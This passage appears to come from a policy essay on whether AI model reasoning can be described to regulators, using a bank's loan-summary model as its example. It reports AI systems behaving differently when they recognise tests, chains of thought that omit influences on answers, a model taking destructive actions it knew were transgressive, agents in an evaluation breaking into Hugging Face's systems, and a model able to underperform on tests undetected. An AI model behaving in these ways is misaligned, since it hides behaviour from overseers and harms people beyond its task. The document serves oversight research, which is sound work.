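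*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a more worrying fault in the readable network. In a small artificial model whose workings the researchers knew, the tool sometimes replaced a chain of steps with several direct links from input to output. The result matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. The usual training penalty on the number of active features encourages this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where two versions of the tool sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

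In lending, that fault could hide what a regulator is looking for. Suppose a model infers an applicant's ethnic origin from her name and postcode, and then describes her less favourably. A tool that turned this chain into direct links would show the name and postcode each slightly affecting the summary, but not the inference about ethnic origin.

Labour is less of an obstacle than it was. Lindsey and colleagues usually had an overall picture of how the model handled a prompt within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it, and AI agents can now carry out some of these investigations. The constraint on the bank is how many decisions the method can explain. A method that explains a quarter of short test prompts would leave most applicants without an explanation, and a loan file is far longer than a test prompt such as the question about Dallas.

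### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it was disappointed by its own and others' progress toward that goal. It doesn't rule out that the goal is achievable or ask others to stop pursuing it.

Some of its reasons bear directly on whether anyone can describe a model fully. Tools that re-express a network's activity as readable features still make substantial errors, which show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment can understate the disabled part's normal role. Models increasingly process long texts, work over many turns and use outside tools, but many circuit studies explain the choice of a single word.

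The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features. Nanda (2025) recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that for the first half of that year the team kept improving a score for how well the tool reconstructed a model's activity, without learning whether the tool was useful. When the team tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, it found that they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

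The team now judges its work by narrower tests with a definite result. In one test, devised by other researchers, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. In another, researchers who think they know why a model misbehaves have to find a small change to its instructions that stops the misbehaviour.

Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about what the announcement meant. One objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by working backward from a use, and that Newton could not have justified mechanics that way. Another thought the failure of full reverse-engineering had been foreseeable for years. Neither comment gives developers a way to produce a complete description of a model today.

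Nanda, who leads the team, has a more modest hope, according to Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview: to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and to fill the gaps with other techniques. That could be very useful for catching dangerous behaviour, but a lender that relied on it for refusal letters would face Rudin's objection to explanations that are right 90% of the time.

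### What interpretability has contributed to release decisions

The DeepMind team's favourite example of useful work is Anthropic's check of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one implying a test and the other a real user. The difference between the recordings gave them a direction in the model's activity that roughly corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This showed that the model's perfect score was misleading, even though the researchers understood very little of how the model worked. The 8% figure is less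 certain, because altering a model's activity can have side effects, and the DeepMind team regards ruling these out as a central difficulty of such work.

Anthropic has continued this work in its system cards, which describe the capabilities and safety of new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it tried several interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment, which looks for deception, sabotage and similar problems. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of tests made it modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic concluded that the model might assist misuse more often in real use than the tests implied. It also gave a less worrying explanation, that the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case the same suspicion would protect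 real users.

The same audit used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. To build it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn the model's internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. If the reconstruction is good, the text must have contained much of the information. With it, they found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

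Sentences like these seem to meet a description requirement, but the training rewards successful reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies by other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it. So the tool helps investigators find problems in a model, but a bank should not copy its output into a letter without checking it.

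Later cards made broader claims about reasoning. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests had revealed the actions. The interpretability evidence addressed whether the model had misunderstood its limits or overridden them, which matters for fixing the problem.

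By November, Anthropic was scoring the internal evidence across whole sets of audit transcripts. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the card barely estimates how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore know that many test results are suspect, but not whether to expect better or worse behaviour in real use.

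In all these cases, interpretability helped Anthropic decide how far to trust its other tests. It did not supply an account of the model that had to be complete before release. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four supports for the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and a review of how the company trained its current models. When Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", it cited recent incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the risk ratings as overall judgements that the company makes after gathering a lot of data, and thinks most of them are good.

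### Showing that a mechanism is absent

Many of the statements a regulator most wants are negative, such as that the model has no hidden goal or does not infer ethnic origin. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives an optimistic view of the field and lists many practical uses for it, but describes the problem of verifying that a dangerous mechanism is absent as "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights anyone can download.

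A positive statement about what a model uses is easier to prove than a negative one. In the Dallas experiment, one successful intervention was enough to show that the model used a representation of Texas. To show that a model never uses ethnic origin, an analyst would have to rule it out in every part of the network, including the parts that the tools cannot read, and for every kind of file.

An unsuccessful search is still some evidence, and how much depends on how often the search would have succeeded. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a certain dangerous mechanism, and the available method would find it a quarter of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to:

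(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

With a method that finds the mechanism 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. These figures are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own work. They wrote in 2025 that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe, because they could easily have missed one. A developer that wants credit for finding nothing should therefore first show how often its method finds planted mechanisms. The hidden-goal exercises already provide a way to measure this.

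Orgad and colleagues also propose that interpretability is useful to a regulator if it makes more kinds of oversight feasible, at a lower cost than blunt measures such as pausing deployment, and in terms that non-experts can follow. One obstacle is that most of the methods need access to a model's weights and internal activity, which the developers of many leading models keep private. A bank that rents such a model could not apply these methods itself, so it would have to rely on what the developer told it or on an inspector with access.

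### What the bank could say about its language model

For the model that summarises loan files, the strength of the available evidence varies with the kind of statement.

| Statement | Support from current methods |
|---|---|
| "Without the mention of a bankruptcy, this summary would have been different." | Strong. The bank can rerun the model several times with and without it, and need not look inside. |
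| "On this file, the model represented the applicant as self-employed, and this affected the summary." | Good when a trace succeeds and an intervention on the original model confirms it. Many traces fail. |
| "These components are enough to produce this behaviour at the stated success rate." | Good for narrow behaviours in the models of up to 7.6 billion parameters that He and colleagues tested. |
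| "The model does this in its early layers, by these steps." | Weak, unless the analyst shows that other defensible settings give the same answer. |
| "The model never infers ethnic origin." | Very weak. An unsuccessful search proves little until someone has measured how much the method misses. |

The two best-supported kinds of statement each concern a single file, and the bank learns whether it can make the second kind only by trying. This fits poorly with a description requirement, which applies before the bank uses the model. The bank could show a regulator a convincing, experimentally confirmed account of how its model handled last month's file and still be unable to promise such an account for the next applicant.

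## Whether a model's own account of its reasoning can be relied on

Interpretability methods fail on many files, but a language model will produce an account of its reasoning for every one. If the bank asks its model why a summary called an applicant's income unreliable, the model will answer at once in fluent English. Many current models also write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) sampled 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and found that 244 treated it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

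### Reasons given afterwards and working written beforehand

When the bank asks for reasons after the summary is finished, the model generates them as it does any other text, from the file, the summary and the question. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasons match the computation that produced the summary. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It adds that asking a model to explain a prediction may change the prediction. If the bank asked for reasons along with every summary, it might get different summaries.

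A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as it works towards an answer. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can help to produce the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why the model sometimes needs the text to reach the answer. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word. A calculation with more successive steps than there are layers has to pass through words the model has already written, much as a person doing long division has to write down the remainders.

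Developers also tend to reward reasoning models for the final answer, not the written reasoning, so training puts less pressure on them to make that reasoning look presentable. For both reasons, a chain of thought is more likely to be accurate than an explanation written for a customer. But the model may write down only some of what influenced it.

### The hint experiment

Researchers usually test for such omissions by planting an influence on the model's answer and checking whether its written reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to a 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In that paper, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to the prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these swayed the models without appearing in the written reasoning.

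Chen and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a bank could not assume that a longer account was more honest.

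Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each test had four steps:

1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Have another language model judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint openly.

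The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. The rate also varied widely with the type of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
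| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The bank could face a situation similar to the hint that was acknowledged least often. An agent that keeps a memory of earlier cases might find that it described the same applicant unfavourably last year, and repeat that judgement without mentioning the memory.

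These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgement. Young also scored the cases by a second method, which searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. On the professor hint, that method gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because many chains of thought mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A word search would also pass a misleading explanation that mentions last year's refusal but says the application was judged on its merits.

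The gap between the chain of thought and the final answer matters more to a customer. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A refusal letter based only on the answer would therefore leave out much of what the chain of thought contained.

The problem also occurs without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a different argument each time. The two arguments cannot both be the real basis for the answers. Reasoning models did better on this test than older models but still had the problem.

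### Tasks that require written working

A model can use a clue such as "the answer is A" without writing anything about it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suspected that this explained many of the omissions. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it collected mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then added clues that led to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright. Others contained a sum or a riddle that the model could solve only by writing out the steps. If the model then gave the right answer, it had almost certainly used the clue.

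Among 21,272 runs with clues that required working, METR found three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This result is far better than those of the hint experiments, partly because METR used a looser standard. For example, it counted a chain of thought as faithful when the model wrote that it had seen the sum in a dream but then worked through it correctly. That standard is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what a model is computing, but an applicant would care that the text gave a false source for the figures.

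METR also had a language model read each chain of thought, without seeing the clue, and guess whether there had been one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with clues and 96.2% of those without. It could usually detect a clue even when the chain of thought didn't mention it. A loan summary would probably be harder to judge. When a model suddenly produces the answer to a problem it cannot solve, there is a visible gap in its reasoning, but an unfavourable summary with plausible reasons looks like any other summary.

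METR's result suggests that the bank should trust the text more on some matters than on others. Averaging 18 months of irregular earnings may require written working, which an officer can check line by line. An applicant's name can lower the model's assessment of her without any written working, so the influence an anti-discrimination regulator would most want to find is among the least certain to appear in the text.

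According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing out a chain of thought. The card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra's chains of thought were also shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty.

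Most of the loss of information was associated with the shorter text, and in several tests it largely disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. It persisted in a test on health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers in the same test, however, cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. A bank would therefore have to recheck whether the chain of thought or the final answer was more informative whenever it changed models.

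OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. OpenAI doesn't expect this trend to reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on 2 December that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

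### Whether explanations help to predict the model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps predict its answers, rather than counting what the explanation leaves out, as hint experiments do. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short profiles of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, along with an explanation. They then changed one or two facts in the profile and had other language models predict the first model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it.

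The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain would be 0.10 / 0.30, or a third. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across all 18 models. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than another model's explanations of the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

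This is the best evidence that a model's stated reasons are informative, but it shows only that they help predict the model's behavior, not that they faithfully describe its reasoning. The rule that seemed to show COMPAS using race would also have scored well on this test. Even for the best models, the stated reasons achieved less than half of the possible improvement in prediction.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The rate for leading models was about 7%. If that rate held for lending, a bank that copied such explanations into 10,000 refusal letters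 would send around 700 that misled readers about how the model would decide a similar case.

In the income task, Mayne and colleagues found that the models' explanations were more often misleading when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. They did not find that the explanations mainly concealed social bias. The explanations seem to have described poorly how the models weighed the most relevant facts, which a refused applicant is also likely to ask about.

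A bank that doubts an explanation can question the model further. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tried follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way. These questions helped a monitor work out what had happened, but they helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought behind it. OpenAI concluded that its models were not forthcoming in their answers to users.

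### When an omission makes an account false

In hint experiments, a chain of thought counts as unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. Like any readable description of a network, a chain of thought has to leave some causes out.

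The researchers applied other tests to chains that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the model still gave the hinted answer. If it didn't, the text had contributed to the answer. More than 20% of the failed chains passed in many settings, and 60% did in one. Further analysis found that a hint could have part of its effect through a chain that never mentioned it. Presumably the model reads the professor's opinion, writes an argument for the professor's answer, and then draws its answer from the argument. The argument is then a real step in the reasoning, but the text omits the reason the model argued for that side.

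Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, one small model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. They took this to suggest that the shorter accounts had been incomplete rather than deceptive. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its attempts would do so at least once in 16 about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>), so the figure does not show that the model usually mentioned the professor. For two other types of hint, extra attempts made little difference. In any case, an applicant receives only one letter, and the bank could not identify the fullest of 16 accounts without already knowing what the others had left out.

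They are still right that an omission doesn't by itself make a text false. Suppose the bank's model reads that an applicant's earnings vary and that another branch refused her last year. Both facts make its summary less favourable, but its chain of thought mentions only the earnings. The text is true if it says that her earnings vary and that this counted against her, but false if it says that the earnings were the only problem. If it calls them "the reason", a reader will probably take that to mean the only reason.

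A loan officer can use a model's summary of its reasoning even if it is incomplete. She can compare the earnings in it with the file, notice that the model counted a maternity leave as unemployment, and correct the summary. Every true statement helps her, as long as she doesn't assume the summary lists everything.

The applicant cannot use it in this way. She might spend a year finding a job with a steady salary, apply again, and be refused because the earlier refusal is still on file. Under Regulation B, the letter would also be unlawful if the earlier refusal was a principal reason. Neither kind of text can therefore serve as the required description by itself. The bank can treat the facts in the text as possible causes, then rerun the model without each one to see which affected the summary. It would also have to test facts the text left out, without being able to tell from the text which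 of them might matter.

### Weighing readable reasoning before release

Korbak and colleagues make a more modest case for chains of thought, arguing that they can help catch misbehaviour even when they are incomplete. For instance, a model that is about to cheat on a task often writes that it will. They consider this means of detection valuable but fragile, because developers could lose it by training models to produce acceptable-looking reasoning, rewarding shorter reasoning, or adopting designs that reason without words.

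They therefore recommend that developers measure how informative a model's chains of thought are, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding whether to train or deploy the model. If readability declined during training, a developer might release an earlier version of the model, or accept a small decline in exchange for a large improvement in behaviour. The proposal sets no minimum for readability, so it is much weaker than a description requirement.

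GPT-6 Astra is an example of such weighing. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought revealed substantially less, published the finding, and released the model anyway because other tests indicated that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 recommendations. OpenAI did follow them, since they called for a judgement and allowed this one. The company has also said that it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the system card does not state the limit. Winter (2026) takes a stricter position in *Suspicious Minds*, holding that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability.

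Developers and deployers have some ways to keep the reasoning readable. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI found that a smaller model given longer to reason could nearly match a larger one in ability and be easier to monitor. It called the extra computation a "monitorability tax", and a bank might well consider it worthwhile for loan files. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an additional training stage that rewards chains of thought for carrying information about the model's output. This training made the chains of thought more informative in all three models where they had previously become less so.

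A law that accepted chains of thought as the required description could make them less reliable. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend even showing chains of thought to users, because doing so could lead companies to train them to look safe and so avoid legal and reputational trouble. A bank that had to send the model's chain of thought to every applicant it refused would want a model that never mentioned facts that were awkward to disclose. Its supplier could provide one by training the chain of thought directly, but the model might still use those facts.

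## Comparison with release tests and safety cases

OpenAI relied mainly on tests when it decided to release GPT-6 Astra despite the model's less readable reasoning. Some developers and governments also want safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Proponents of a description requirement have to explain what it would add to tests and safety cases.

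### How release comes to depend on tests

Under evaluation-gated release, a developer releases a model only if its results on set tests are acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a policy of this kind. It works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI names the dangers. It tracks three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
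2. It sets two thresholds for each ability. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk, and one at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of threat.
3. It chooses automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Experts can follow up with slower studies.
4. A group of company leaders reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.
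5. If it has, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before release. At the Critical level, it needs them during development too.
6. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and the company's top leadership decides.

OpenAI can therefore still release a model with a dangerous score if a second round of tests shows that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing of one model, Astra. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Directed by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

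OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI then released Astra, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching that level. The company was revising its standard within weeks of applying it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

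### Release tests in American and European law

No US federal statute makes a model's release depend on test results. According to the news site Forkast, the government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release in June 2026 under a voluntary framework that gives the government access to models before release. The executive order behind the framework disclaims any licensing requirement. However, OpenAI initially limited the model's release at the government's request, and an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

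GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' own frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and report on it. Companies can still change what their frameworks promise. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, and the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

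Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find, but it sets no pass mark. Article 9 comes closer to a release test for high-risk systems such as the bank's credit model. The provider must test the system before marketing it, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, but the provider chooses thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Like article 13, article 9 will not apply to credit models until December 2027.

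### What a passed test shows

Passing a test is evidence about cases like those in the test, and the evidence is stronger when there are more of them. If a model fails each case independently with probability *p*, it passes all *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A developer that sees no failures in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, an agent handling a million tasks a day would fail nearly 10,000 of them.

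One of OpenAI's tests of Astra followed an incident in which agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor in such situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

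Tests of dangerous abilities are also more informative when the model succeeds. Astra showed that it could break out of a browser by doing so. If it had failed, the reason might have been that the testers gave it the wrong tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

A test policy also covers only the dangers it lists. OpenAI tracks an ability only if, among other conditions, the company can measure it and the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions would exclude a model that wrongly refused credit to 50,000 people.

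### When a model recognises the test

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that the model treats test cases like real ones. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests as tests with a probability of 99.72%. Such recognition can change a model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested.

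In a study of models that reason about how they will be graded, OpenAI quotes one working out which answer would earn the highest reward. The company wants its models to avoid causing harm because they are actually aligned. A model that behaves well to get a good grade might behave differently once it concludes that nobody is grading it. Until then, its test results would look the same as an aligned model's.

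Developers usually measure how often a model recognises a test by counting how often it mentions being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less often when it does. Chains of thought omit many other influences on a model's behaviour, so the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

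OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise by replaying real conversations. It removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, has a new model continue the conversations and counts the undesired responses. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper on the method, finds that models suspect a test about as often in these replays as in real use.

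The replays also predicted behaviour better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a post on the same work, looks at the kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed at least 1.5-fold with the release of GPT-5.4. The replays correctly predicted whether each would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, which is barely better than chance.

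This is a real improvement for chatbots, but it helps less with agents, because a replay would also have to recreate the files, websites and other systems that the agent acts on. It also cannot rule out rare failures. By the earlier formula, even 1.3 million conversations without a failure would rule out only rates above about one in 430,000.

A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do this without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to. That does not show that Astra does so unprompted, but it makes a low score from such a model weaker evidence than it used to be.

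### What a safety case contains

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its test results and everything else it knows make a particular use safe enough. Operators of British nuclear plants, offshore oil installations and railways already write such cases, and a regulator must approve them before granting a licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what one might look like for a general-purpose model.

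| Part | Content in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The system does not pose an unacceptable risk, meaning a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. |
| Sub-claims | The system could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts have identified the abilities that would make it possible, and the system falls short of the danger level for each. |
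| Evidence | Records of the expert consultation, test results, a report from outside specialists who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add. |
| Stated setting | Anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's servers, and an AI monitor reports suspected misuse to staff. The developer must write a new case once the model has improved by a set amount. |

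A reviewer checks whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the top claim, and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Under a test policy, a score below the threshold is usually enough to allow release, but in a safety case the developer must also justify the threshold by showing that models below it are safe to release in the proposed way.

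The risk limit in the sketch is a yearly chance of an accident below one in ten million. By the formula for passed tests, demonstrating this from experience alone would take about 30 million years without an accident, so the argument has to go beyond observation.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to connect test results to such a limit. The developer has specialists try to get past its safeguards and records how much effort this takes. It then uses a model to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up at that level of difficulty, and combines this with estimates of the harm the rest could do. After release, it keeps testing, and if the estimated risk rises too far, it strengthens the safeguards or changes how people can use the system.

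Buhl and colleagues list four arguments a developer could make in a safety case: the system is too weak to do serious harm, outside controls prevent it from doing so, it reliably chooses not to, or other AI systems have verified that it won't. Most early cases use the first argument, which OpenAI can no longer make about Astra and cyberattacks. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting the other three. They expected that as models learned to adjust their behaviour to pass tests, safety cases might increasingly need evidence of how the models work inside, which even the developers lacked.

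### Criticism from safety engineers

There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer in any industry, although Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that AI researchers justify borrowing the idea by pointing to its use in aviation and nuclear power. That justification holds only if they also borrow those industries' methods, and Feakins and colleagues think the researchers mostly haven't.

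In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases concentrate on release, when developers argue that the finished model is safe because they have found nothing wrong with it. They respond that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. A safety case begun at the end of development can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms a decision the company has already made.

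They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. It leaves out the reasoning that should connect the two, which is the part a reviewer most needs to examine.

The criticism about timing is not entirely fair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend drafting the argument during development and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the treatment too brief. They are right that a developer could record far more about its choices than most AI safety cases contain.

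It is less clear how much those records would prove. An engineer can usually explain why a thicker blade is less likely to break, but a developer that records removing texts about pathogens from its training data still has to test the finished model to find out whether the dangerous ability is gone. The worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* has the same limitation. The developer cannot remove all weapons-related information, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds a second method because the first is imperfect, and accepts the remaining risk. Each step is sensible, but only testing shows how well it worked. Even a complete history of how a company trained a model wouldn't describe the model's reasoning.

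### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested a real example. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument runs as follows:

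1. To cause severe harm, such a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm in this way.

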